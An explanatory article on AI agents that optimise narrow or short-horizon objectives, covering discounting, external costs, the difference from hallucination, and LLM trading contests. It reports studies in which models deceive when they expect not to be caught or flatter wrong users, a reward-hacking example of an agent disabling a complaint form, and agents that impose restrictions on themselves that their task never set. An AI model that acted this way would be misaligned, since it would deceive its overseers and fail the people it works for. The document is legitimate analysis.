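# AI agents that pursue local objectives at the expense of long-term or system-wide outcomes

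## What it means for an agent to optimise a local objective

An AI agent is an AI system that observes a situation and chooses actions that change it, in pursuit of an objective. Examples include a program that buys and sells shares, and a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that a company has connected to its ordering system and told to keep a shop in stock. An objective is local when it covers only part of what matters, such as the near future, one party's gain or one stage of a longer process. An agent with a local objective can follow its instructions exactly, on correct information and within the rules, and still leave its owner poorer a month later or leave other people with costs to pay.

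### Agents, trajectories and horizons

Definitions of "agent" vary a good deal. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat. Some newer ones require a language model that can plan over many steps. The loop between acting and observing matters most here. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) includes this loop in its definition by specifying that an agent's actions affect the states that follow. A chatbot that answers one question and then shuts down hardly has this property, but a trading program does, because each order changes the account, and perhaps the price, that the program will face next.

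A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), where each s is a state of the world and each a is an action. A trajectory can be bad even if no single action in it looks wrong. For example, suppose a tank holds 40 litres and refills at 8 litres a day, and a user draws 10 litres a day. The tank meets the demand in full for sixteen days and falls short on the seventeenth, although each withdrawal looks fine on its own.

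An agent's horizon is how far ahead it counts consequences when it makes a choice. The user of the tank has a horizon of one day if only today's 10 litres affect the decision. An objective can also be narrow because it leaves people out. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), which concerns the training of language models to serve their users, argues that designers have to make explicit whose welfare a system optimises and over what horizon. People specify little about either in most of the objectives they give to agents.

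### Two ways for a sound action to do harm

An action is locally valid when it is permitted, does not rest on a false belief and serves the agent's immediate objective. These conditions rule out the more familiar explanations for a bad result, which are that the agent broke a rule, misread the facts or was incompetent at its task. A locally valid action can still cause harm, which takes two forms.

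Behaviour is self-defeating when it worsens the agent's later results by the agent's own measure. A shop agent that raises this week's profit by selling goods it cannot deliver will lose customers next month, and its objective includes next month's profit too. An external cost is harm to others that is not part of the agent's objective. If the same agent saves money by dumping its packaging in the neighbour's yard, its profit may stay higher indefinitely.

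The two call for different remedies, and a small calculation shows why.

### The discount factor

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards, has a standard way of writing down a horizon. The agent maximises the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each one shrunk according to how far off it lies:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.5 a reward ten steps later keeps about a thousandth of its value, and at γ = 0.95 it keeps about 60 per cent. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone with a low battery hovering over a dense cluster of users. If it stays, it earns a high reward now but may soon end the mission. Flying off to recharge reduces its immediate reward but can bring a higher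 return.

Now suppose an agent must choose once between two options. Option A pays 10 now and 2 in every later round. Option B pays 6 in every round, starting now. Because γ + γ² + γ³ + … adds up to γ/(1 − γ), the two are worth

A: 10 + 2γ/(1 − γ)  B: 6/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both by (1 − γ) shows that A is ahead only when 10 − 8γ > 6, that is, when γ < 0.5. Without discounting, the options are tied at 12 each after two rounds, and A falls behind by another 4 in each round after that.

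"The agent's own measure" means the quantity the agent pursues, such as money or electricity supplied. Choosing A is self-defeating by that measure because the agent's later results are lower than they could have been, even though an agent with γ = 0.3 that takes A has maximised its discounted sum. This is a failure if somebody wanted the later results, and usually somebody did. The owner of a trading account, for example, wants to have an account next year, and the short horizon came from the agent's training or the way it picks its actions, not from the owner.

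A slightly longer horizon is not always better. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a toy environment in which the left branch gives an immediate reward of 10 and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. With a discount factor of γ, the right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between roughly 0.28 and 0.72. Very short-sighted and very patient agents both take the 10. An agent in between chooses the right branch because it values the 50 but gives too little weight to the later loss, and it ends with a total reward of 0.

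Most language-model agents have no explicitly set discount factor γ, yet they can behave as if it were close to zero. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in a setting where missing information could not explain the failures. Their agents answered questions by following links through a network of facts that always contained a path to the answer, with a score available for every move. When agents took the best-scoring link at each step, accuracy fell steeply as the required path grew longer. The researchers also planted traps, which were links that scored well immediately but led to poor regions of the network. The step-by-step agents often took these on the first move, while agents that simulated later moves before choosing did so much less often. All the methods performed alike when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all of them failed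 when the first move was forced into the trap.

Wang and colleagues also prove that for any rule that scores actions one step at a time and ranks one above another, there is an environment in which following the rule earns zero while another course of action earns an arbitrarily large reward. The proof puts the large reward behind the lower-scoring action. This is a worst-case result and doesn't establish how often real environments are arranged that way. The experiments ran mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so the error rates are weak evidence about today's strongest agents. The experiments still show that an agent can have every relevant fact and choose as though only the next step mattered.

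### When other people pay

So far, the options have affected only the agent. Suppose now that option B, which gives the agent 6 a round, also takes 5 a round from other people, and that a new option C gives the agent 4 a round. Neither A nor C harms anyone else. B is worth 6/(1 − γ) to the agent and C is worth 4/(1 − γ), so the agent prefers B to C at any γ. But the combined total for the agent and the others is only 1 a round under B, compared with 4 under C.

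| Option | Agent receives | Others lose | Worth to agent, γ = 0.3 | Worth to agent, γ = 0.95 | Worth to everyone, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 now, then 2 a round | nothing | 10.9 | 48 | 48 |
| B | 6 a round | 5 a round | 8.6 | 120 | 20 |
| C | 4 a round | nothing | 5.7 | 80 | 80 |

Raising γ from 0.3 to 0.95 makes the agent patient enough to avoid the self-defeating choice, so it switches from A to B. Greater patience doesn't make the agent account for harm to others, though, and in this example it makes the overall outcome worse, because B is the only option that hurts other people. The joint result, with later rounds discounted at 0.95, is 20 under B, compared with 48 under A. To get the agent to choose C, somebody has to add the others' loss to its objective, for instance through a penalty of more than 2 per round for the damage.

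All this assumes that the people harmed cannot respond. If they instead stop dealing with the agent after being harmed, so that B gives it 6 now and only 1 in each later round, any agent with γ above 0.4 prefers C to B, because harming others lowers its own later payoffs. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) reports a similar pattern among language-model agents in a repeated donation game, where a player gives up some of its own payoff to help another and the agents gossip about one another's conduct. Across discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, most of the models cooperated more as the factor rose. Patience can therefore restrain an agent from harming others, but only if something such as reputation or retaliation turns that harm into a later loss for the agent. This does not happen when the victims are anonymous, scattered or unaware of who hurt them.

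Better agents will not necessarily close this gap. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that competent agents acting rationally for the people they represent can produce poor results for the group. An agent that is better at getting its own user 6 instead of 4 is also better at imposing the loss of 5 on others.

### Showing that the harm was avoidable

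To judge whether anyone's choices were to blame for a bad outcome, we can compare it with the planner benchmark, which is the best result that a single decision-maker who counted everyone's interests could reach under the same rules. The comparison is necessary because some bad outcomes have other causes. Some reserves run out whatever their users do, and prices sometimes fall because the news is bad. With options A, B and C, and γ = 0.95, the planner picks C, so an agent that picks B causes an avoidable loss of 3 a round.

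In a real or simulated system the calculation takes more work. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write each participant's discounted results as U and the sum over all participants as W. Their planner chooses the policy that maximises W. In a second calculation, called open access, each participant maximises its own U while the others' policies stay fixed. Both calculations use the same physical rules and available actions, and differ only in whose results count. If real agents do worse than the open-access calculation, selfishness alone cannot explain the damage, and a short horizon is a possible cause. In their experiment, language-model agents drained a shared energy reserve that the planner's policy would have preserved.

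The benchmark has limits. A planner chooses for everyone at once, which no participant can do, so the comparison shows that the group could have avoided the harm, but not whether any single agent could have. The result also depends on how gains and losses are weighed across people. For example, "4 against 1" treats a unit lost by a stranger as equal to a unit gained by the agent. And when researchers search only simple policies, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did, finding one that works proves the harm was avoidable, but finding none would be only weak evidence that it was unavoidable.

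### From fisheries to cleaning robots

Economists worked out most of this long before AI agents existed. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, attributed the decline of fisheries to common property. Because nobody owns the fish in the sea, boats keep joining until income no longer exceeds cost. A year later, Anthony Scott analysed a precursor of the planner benchmark, a sole owner of a fishery who considers how today's catch affects next year's.

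The best-known version is Hardin's later paper, *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes herdsmen who share a pasture. Each keeps the whole gain from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the harm from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that William Forster Lloyd had made the same point in lectures in the 1830s. They add that economists usually credit Gordon and Scott, whom Hardin does not mention, with the first statement of the modern theory.

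The pasture combines the two forms of harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an extra animal earns its owner 1 and does 3 of damage to the pasture, spread evenly over ten herdsmen. The owner comes out 0.7 ahead and the other nine lose a total of 2.7, which is an external cost. If all ten add an animal, each gains 1 and loses 3, ending up 2 worse off. Their choices are collectively self-defeating, though each was correct given what the others did. Better information would not have helped, because Hardin's herdsman already understands the pasture perfectly well.

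The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career showing that people often avoid the "ruin to all" that Hardin thought freedom in a commons brings. Her 1990 book described communities that had kept shared resources going through monitoring and graduated penalties. *Beyond Markets and States*, her Nobel lecture, summarised laboratory experiments in which isolated and anonymous people took too much from a common pool. Just letting them talk reduced the overuse and raised their joint earnings, which standard game theory had not predicted. Software agents that different owners run in the same market are often isolated and anonymous in the same way.

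AI safety researchers first treated local objectives mostly as a problem with single machines. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so the robot may do serious damage for even a tiny advantage in its task. Amodei and colleagues attribute this to a fault in the objective, which would remain even with perfect learning and unlimited data. They also treat avoiding side effects as a proxy for the real goal of avoiding harm to others, since nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. Researchers later proposed penalties on an agent's impact. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) describes two of these, relative reachability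 and attainable utility preservation, as promising but not yet ready for large, changing environments.

In the vase example, the harm falls on the owner rather than the robot. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) covers cases like that of the herdsmen, in which agents harm themselves. It defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that could have done well behaves in a way that worsens its own outcome because of what other agents do. The definition does not require any agent to be malicious.

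## How this failure differs from factual error and hallucination

An AI agent with a local objective can cause damage without getting its facts wrong or making anything up, though people tend to suspect those causes. The distinction affects how to fix the problem, because better information corrects a mistaken belief but may not help when the objective is too narrow.

### Errors and hallucinations in text

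A factual error is a false statement or belief, whatever its cause. A model that faithfully copies a price from an outdated catalogue makes one. The narrower term hallucination usually means that a model invents information or contradicts information it has. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) describes two common ways to classify hallucinations. The first separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the input, from extrinsic ones, which conflict with the training data or with reality. If an article reports that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine, a summary saying the regulator rejected it is an intrinsic hallucination. The second separates failures of factuality (being right about the world) from failures of faithfulness (sticking to the source).

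These standards can conflict. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. This is true of the world but unfaithful to the passage, so researchers from different fields would label it differently. Liu and colleagues therefore ask anyone who uses the term to specify what counts as true, how much of that information the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when sources disagree. An output is then a hallucination if it implies at least one claim that is false under those specifications.

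### Hallucinated actions

An agent can also hallucinate by acting. In another example from Liu and colleagues, an agent has to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", and it clicks a Submit button that does not exist. Liu and colleagues count this as a hallucination because the agent's belief about the page is wrong. They do not count cases in which the agent's beliefs are correct but it picks a bad action (a planning error) or ignores the goal (a failure to follow instructions).

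*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It defines wrong actions as incorrect or suboptimal actions that lead to an unwanted or failed outcome, and hallucinated actions as the subset that result from fabricated or misperceived information. For example, clicking a non-existent button is a hallucinated action, while navigating to the wrong page is merely a wrong one. Bad planning or unfamiliarity with the software can cause wrong actions without any hallucination.

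Zhang and colleagues built their test by running agents on existing benchmarks, finding moments when hallucination was likely, and saving everything the agent could see at that point. They then asked a range of models for the next action. In one case, an agent has just messaged a colleague called Mike and tries to open a conversation with Mark. The click fails and the screen still shows the conversation with Mike, but the agent carries on as if the click had worked and sends Mark's password to Mike. The models that completed the evaluation, all from 2025 or earlier, had hallucination rates of 29 to 44 per cent. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers chose moments when mistakes were likely. Another language model graded the responses and agreed with human graders on about three quarters of a sample.

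Some definitions of hallucination are broader. Zhang and colleagues list three kinds of unfaithfulness: to the task instructions, to the interaction history, and to what the agent observes. The first kind includes actions that overstep constraints or pursue irrelevant goals. An agent that understood its instructions perfectly and departed from them would therefore count as hallucinating, even though it had fabricated and misperceived nothing. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own account of what makes an action hallucinated.

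*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), sorts hallucinations by the stage of an agent's work at which they occur: reasoning, execution, perception, memory, and communication with other agents. An execution hallucination, for instance, is a claim to have completed a step that never happened. The reasoning category is much wider and includes misread goals, subtasks in the wrong order, and plausible plans with flawed logic. One cause is an agent's mistaken belief that it has considered every relevant factor. Cossio counts departures from instructions and ethical violations as hallucinations, and reports a formal definition under which any output that differs from the single correct one is a hallucination.

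One term can cover both an agent that invents a stock figure and an agent that ignores next month's consequences, but these failures need different fixes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) separates them in its seven categories of failure in long tasks. It classifies a database agent's belief that every table has a "created_at" column as a false assumption, and deleting the backup before the agent has finished moving the data as a planning error. A single failed run can have several of these labels, so finding a false belief in a run doesn't prove that the belief caused the harm.

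### Giving the agent all the facts

One way to distinguish this failure from factual error or hallucination is to give the agent every relevant fact and check whether it would still act the same way. If it would, the fault lies in what it optimises.

Suppose a factory's assembly and maintenance departments use the same bearings, and the only supplier can deliver 100 a week. Assembly uses 60 a week and maintenance needs 40. A purchasing agent orders for assembly every Monday, before maintenance places its own order. This Monday, assembly has 60 bearings in stock.

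Suppose two versions of the agent each order 100 bearings. The misreading agent is told to top the shelf up to 120, but it misreads the stock count of 60 as 20. The stockpiling agent is told to make a shortage in assembly as unlikely as possible. It reads the 60 correctly and orders that many because each extra bearing lowers the risk slightly and storage is cheap. In both cases, maintenance gets no bearings that week.

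Once the misreading agent learns that the shelf holds 60 bearings, it orders 60, which leaves 40 for maintenance. The stockpiling agent still orders 100 after learning all the facts, including that maintenance needs 40 and will have to stop work without them. Its objective gives no weight to maintenance, so the extra facts cannot change which order scores best.

The test is harder to run on a real language model than on an invented one, because a real agent may not use a fact it has been given. In the frozen moments of *MIRAGE-Bench*, the information needed for a correct action was already available, including the screen that still showed Mike's conversation. Before attributing a failure to the objective, a tester should therefore check that the agent has taken the fact in, for example by asking it to report the stock figure.

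*OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for long-term personal assistants, allows this kind of check by tracking which facts an agent acquired, which were still visible when it decided, and what it then did. Only one of the three most frequent problems was missing or unassembled information. The other two were that agents failed to use follow-ups and retries, and that they imposed restrictions on themselves that were not in the task. One agent recorded a rejection as a requirement to wait for another document and was still waiting days later, though the rejection had set no such condition. That agent had seen the right record but saved a false version of it, so its failure is the same kind as the misreading agent's.

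Telling an agent a fact can also hint at what its owner wants. If the stockpiling agent is a language model and someone tells it that maintenance will have to stop work, it may order fewer bearings because it infers that its owner wants some left for maintenance. Its original behavior would then look like the result of ignorance, even though the new information had in effect changed its instructions. Neutral wording and repeated runs reduce this problem but don't remove it.

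### What checks can catch

Comparing the agent's stock figure with the stock record immediately reveals a misreading. The same kind of check can catch misread deliveries in Vending-Bench, a simulated shop. The agent's tone is a much less reliable sign of error. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3 per cent of the models' wrong answers carried no hedge. The error rate was 64 per cent for hedged answers and 40 per cent for unhedged ones.

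The stockpiling agent passes the comparison with the record, and it would pass a check of any sources it cited. Examining each step separately does not help either. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, sort the internal failures of agents by five questions:

- Did the user authorise the action?
- Can the system support it?
- Does the agent's view of the facts rest on evidence?
- Did it follow the required procedure?
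- Is it keeping correct track of what has happened so far?

For the stockpiling agent, the answer to all five questions is yes. Ordering is its job, the supplier can deliver 100, the figure is right, no rule requires it to consult maintenance, and it records the order accurately. The factory could require maintenance's consent for large orders, and an agent that ordered without it would then fail the procedural question, but somebody would have to anticipate the problem to write that rule.

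Harm of this kind appears over a longer period or across more of the system. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends measuring each step for constraints that must always hold, such as never running unapproved code, and measuring whole runs when deciding whether to release a system in a high-risk field. It also recommends delayed-effect probes, which are tests in which the harm arises only after intermediate actions. Even a measure of the whole run will miss the harm from the stockpiling agent if it covers only assembly, which never runs short. Detecting that harm requires checking the shelf in maintenance. It is also much easier to tell that a run went badly than to find the step responsible.

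The two failures also need different fixes. The misreading agent needs a more reliable feed from the stock system, or a second reading before it orders. Better information could make the stockpiling agent more harmful, since an accurate forecast of maintenance's orders would let it order just before maintenance does. A penalty for shortages in maintenance, a cap of 60 bearings, or a buyer who orders for both departments would help.

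### An agent that does not see the effect coming

Now suppose that maintenance also services assembly's conveyor belt. Maintenance has no bearings, so it skips the service, the belt fails in week six, and assembly stops. The stockpiling agent has now damaged its results by its own measure. It read every figure correctly but did not foresee the breakdown, so its failure looks at least partly like ignorance.

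*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) describes a household robot that opens a window to let out smoke and fails to predict that the wind will blow loose papers into a spill, though it may have perceived the window, the papers and the spill correctly. Asking such an agent how confident it is may not reveal the missing prediction. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) points out that an agent's confidence can be well calibrated within an incomplete picture of its task, so the agent registers no uncertainty about whatever the picture omits. The purchasing agent, for example, is rightly sure about assembly's stock but does not consider the belt.

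A tester can narrow down the cause by supplying the facts in stages and noting when the order changes.

| What the tester adds | If the order changes at this point, the agent lacked |
|---|---|
| The correct stock figure | a true belief about the present |
| Who services the belt, and with what parts | knowledge of how the factory works |
| "An order of 100 will stop the belt in week six" | a prediction it could have worked out |
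| Nothing further, and the order never changes | an objective or horizon that gives week six enough weight |

The third row describes real agents, such as those that fell for the planted traps in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Letting those agents keep several candidate paths open improved their results only slightly and temporarily, because they still ranked the paths by immediate scores.

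Qian and colleagues gave agents a simulator in which to try out actions first. For the games, navigation and robot tasks, the simulator was a copy of the environment itself, so its predictions were accurate. Across these tasks and a set of visual questions, some agents consulted the simulator in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, and agents misused its predictions about 15 per cent of the time. On the interactive tasks, most of the models did slightly worse on average with access to it, except for the GPT-5 family. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may use such tools better, but in this study access to predictions did not ensure that agents used them when choosing actions.

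Classifying the middle case is partly a matter of judgement. An agent that considers week six and wrongly predicts that the belt will hold has made a factual error. If the agent never considers week six because nothing in its objective or training made that week matter, the failure is better classed as pursuit of a local objective, even if a colleague could correct it with one sentence. The agent's ignorance comes from its short horizon, so it will need a similar correction next time.

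### The case for a single cause

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) derives hallucination, strategic deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) from the same source, an agent that acts rationally on a wrong model of the world. This view would make much of the distinction in this section unnecessary.

Their basic model has an agent that can either agree with a mistaken user or correct the user. Agreeing wins approval with probability p_S and correcting wins it with probability p_H. The agent has to learn these probabilities from feedback, but it can only represent worlds in which they add up to 1. It believes that agreeing wins approval with some probability θ and correcting with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot conceive of users who often approve of both. If it agrees a share π of the time, the belief that best fits its experience is

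θ* = π·p_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H)

and it prefers to agree whenever θ* is above 0.5.

If p_H = 0.8 and p_S = 0.6, correcting the user works better than agreeing, and an agent that knew both numbers would always correct. But an agent that starts out always agreeing (π = 1) arrives at θ* = 0.6, concludes that agreeing works better, and keeps agreeing. An agent that starts out always correcting arrives at θ* = 0.2 and keeps correcting. In both cases, the agent's habit produces the evidence that supports it. Xu and colleagues prove that such an agent is certain to settle on honesty only if p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below 0.5. They use the same mathematics for hallucination, with a fluent falsehood in place of agreement and a less fluent truth in place of correction.

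Xu and colleagues model deception separately, with an agent that misjudges its chance of being caught. In their experiment, the reward was 10 for honesty, 100 for successful deception and -100 for getting caught, so deception was worthwhile only if the chance of being caught was below 0.45. They used prompts to give six language models optimistic, mixed or pessimistic beliefs about that chance. Models given optimistic beliefs deceived almost every time, even as being caught became certain, and those given pessimistic beliefs almost never did, even when there was no risk. Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the beliefs built into an agent, and that developers should shape those beliefs instead of relying on rewards.

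The argument explains well how a false belief can survive endless feedback, and it gives reason not to assume that the misreading agent will learn from experience. It does not explain misbehaviour in general, because agents with accurate beliefs can also misbehave under the same theory. Xu and colleagues prove that if the numbers are swapped, so that p_S = 0.8 and p_H = 0.6, an agent with a perfectly accurate model always agrees with the mistaken user. They also note that a correctly informed agent deceives whenever the true risk of capture is below the threshold. In the sycophancy model, the agent values only approval, so its objective was too narrow before it learned anything. Likewise, the stockpiling agent has an accurate picture of its situation, and the harmful order scores best under its objective.

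A related weakness of the proposed remedy is that when the risk of capture is zero, the pessimistic agents stay honest because they believe something false. According to the model, they should start to deceive if they are given all the facts. The experiment is also weaker evidence about beliefs than it first appears, since a prompt that describes the risk as tiny may partly encourage agents to take it.

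Pursuing a narrow objective, such as a test score, can also cause hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while admitting uncertainty scores 0. The all-the-facts test still separates the guessing model from the stockpiling agent, because the model would give the right answer if it knew it, whereas the agent knows everything relevant and orders 100 anyway.

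### Reward hacking and deception

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to measure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives an example from language model training. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so models trained on their ratings learn to maximise apparent confidence instead of accuracy. Suppose the factory's management measures shortages by counting complaints. A purchasing agent that disabled the complaint form would be reward hacking. The stockpiling agent, by contrast, does what its owner asked, and assembly does have its bearings. A more accurate count of assembly's shortages would expose the agent that disabled the form but would not stop the stockpiling.

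Deception involves getting someone to believe something false. The stockpiling agent places its order openly and would give its true reason if asked. A narrow objective can give an agent a motive to lie. If the agent falsely reported that the shelf held 20 to make its order look justified, both faults would be present. In the original case, an auditor who searches the agent's messages for false statements will find none.

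## A trading agent that damages its own account

Self-defeating behaviour is easiest to measure when an agent trades with its owner's money, because success for both is measured in dollars, the owner bears the losses, and results arrive within hours or days. In October 2025 the startup Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade with in its Alpha Arena contest. Seventeen days later, four of them had each lost at least 30 per cent of their money. Such losses can come from a series of trades that each look sensible or from bad forecasting, and it takes some arithmetic to tell which.

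### Six models with $10,000 each

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a trading test of six models: Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek v3.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All six received the same prompt and market data, with the single goal of maximising profit. They traded perpetual futures on the Hyperliquid exchange. These contracts follow the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. A trader can bet on a rise or a fall and can use leverage, which means holding a position larger than the money put up for it. At 20 times leverage, $1,000 controls $20,000, so a 1 per cent price move gains or loses $200. If losses use up most of the money behind a position, the exchange closes it by force, which is called liquidation.

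Every two or three minutes, each model received recent prices, some technical indicators and the state of its account. It could buy, sell, hold or close, and it chose the size and leverage. The models got no news, and their only record of past decisions was their open positions and the exit plans for them.

Published figures for the final balances conflict. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives balances shared by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, but notes that the tournament's website showed worse ones. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* gives each model's profit or loss, which implies the balances in the last column.

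| Model | Final balance, ForkLog | Final balance implied by Protos |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,469 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,733 |

Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports that GPT-5 lost more than 62 per cent, which fits the lower figure. With either figure, the six together lost 28 to 30 per cent of their $60,000.

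According to Protos, Gemini made 238 trades and Claude made 38, and every model made money on just 25 to 30 per cent of its trades. Qwen paid the most in fees, $1,654, and Gemini paid $1,331. Gemini's fees were less than a quarter of its $5,671 loss, so most of that loss came from the trades themselves.

Nof1 published one of Claude's trades in full. On 19 October, with $10,259 in its account, Claude used 20 times leverage to buy 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000, a position of roughly $67,000. It planned to sell if the price rose to $111,000, for a gain of about $1,840, or fell to $106,361, for a loss of about $1,030, a tenth of the account. It kept to this plan through 443 consecutive evaluations over almost sixteen hours, until the price reached $111,000. Just before that, Claude's three open positions were worth $91,000 in total, or 7.4 times its account, so a 1 per cent fall in all three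 coins would have cost it 7.4 per cent of the account. The account was then up 23 per cent, but two weeks later it was down 31 or 42 per cent, depending on the source.

### When the average account grows and the typical one shrinks

A much simpler bet shows how stake size can ruin an agent that really is good at picking trades. Suppose an agent can bet again and again with a 60 per cent chance of winning, and each time gains or loses exactly what it stakes. If it stakes a fraction f of its account, a win multiplies the account by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The average result of one bet is

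0.6(1 + f) + 0.4(1 − f) = 1 + 0.2f

With half the account at stake, f = 0.5 and the average gain is 10 per cent a bet.

If the agent makes ten such bets and gets the expected six wins and four losses, its account is multiplied by 1.5⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about 0.71, so $10,000 becomes $7,119. One win and one loss together leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the money in either order, because the loss takes half of a larger account or the win adds half to a smaller one.

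For n bets with k wins, the account is multiplied by (1 + f)ᵏ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Taking the logarithm and dividing by n gives the growth rate per bet. Over many bets the share of wins k/n settles at 0.6, so the growth rate settles at

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

At f = 0.5 this is −0.034, which means that the typical account shrinks by a little over 3 per cent a bet. To find the best stake, set the slope to zero:

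0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f) = 0

This gives 0.6(1 − f) = 0.4(1 + f), so f = 0.2. The slope falls as f rises, so growth is highest at this stake. Gamblers and investors call this rule for choosing a stake the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. Above a stake of about 0.39, the growth rate turns negative.

| Share of account staked | Average gain per bet | Typical growth per bet | $10,000 after 60 wins and 40 losses |
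|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 1.5% | $45,000 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 2.0% | $74,900 |
| 0.4 | 8% | −0.2% | $7,830 |
| 0.5 | 10% | −3.3% | $334 |

Average wealth is higher than typical wealth because a few very lucky runs pull the average up. At f = 0.5, ten wins in a row turn $10,000 into about $577,000. That happens in only 0.6 per cent of runs, but those runs account for 13 per cent of the average. An owner with one account gets only one run, and 62 per cent of ten-bet runs end with less than they started with. After a hundred bets, about three quarters do.

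An agent that maximises its average dollar gain on each bet will stake everything, since 1 + 0.2f is largest at f = 1, and its first loss will leave it with nothing. A longer horizon doesn't fix this, because the average after n bets is (1 + 0.2f)ⁿ, which is also largest at f = 1 for any n. An agent that instead maximises the average logarithm of its account stakes 0.2 of it every time and never needs to look past the next bet. The fault is therefore in the measure, and raising the discount factor wouldn't correct it. Staking half the account is self-defeating for an agent that is supposed to grow one particular account, which is how Alpha Arena ranked its contestants, but not for an agent whose measure is average dollars. Nof1 showed the models their Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, to discourage reckless trading, but the stated goal remained profit.

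### What fees do to a small edge

Few traders have anything like a 60 per cent chance on an even bet. At 51 per cent, the average gain is 2 per cent of the stake, the best stake is 2 per cent of the account, and the typical account grows by only 0.02 per cent a bet. Now add a fee of 3 per cent of the stake. The average gain becomes 0.51 − 0.49 − 0.03 = −0.01 of the stake, and the growth rate at the same stake becomes

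0.51 ln(1 + 0.02 × 0.97) + 0.49 ln(1 − 0.02 × 1.03) ≈ −0.0004

After 1,000 bets with 510 wins, $10,000 grows to $12,200 without the fee but shrinks to $6,700 with it. No other stake would make the typical account grow, because the typical account never grows faster than the average one, and the average account loses money with the fee.

Nof1 saw this in test runs before the season began. Trading costs dominated the results because the agents traded too often and took "quick, tiny gains that fees erased". Nof1 changed the prompt to require an exit plan for every trade, encouraged fewer and larger positions, introduced leverage, and tied position size to the model's stated confidence. Waiting for a bigger price move helps because the agent pays one fee for a larger gain, but leverage doesn't, since the fee is charged on the whole position and grows with the gain. Larger positions also push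 an agent towards the bottom rows of the table above.

Trading costs can be considerable even at low rates. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard rate of 0.055 per cent for buying and the same for selling on the same exchange. At that rate, Claude's bitcoin trade would have cost about $74, or 0.7 per cent of its account. This is small compared with a gain of $1,840, but it would wipe out the profit on a price move of 0.1 per cent.

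Barton and colleagues followed two fleets of agents through much of 2026. In the first, agents traded joke cryptocurrencies with users' real money in 3,505 accounts for 21 days, under a deliberately harsh fee of 2.3 per cent per swap. A coin had to rise by 4.8 per cent before an agent could buy and sell it without a loss, and swapping an account's whole balance thirty times would have halved it even if prices had not changed. The median account ended with 49 per cent of its starting value. The second fleet traded perpetual futures at much lower fees, mostly with simulated money at live prices, and lost $217,000 in about seven weeks. Without fees it would still have lost $148,000, so fees explain only about a third of that loss.

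### Fixed leverage and holdings that move together

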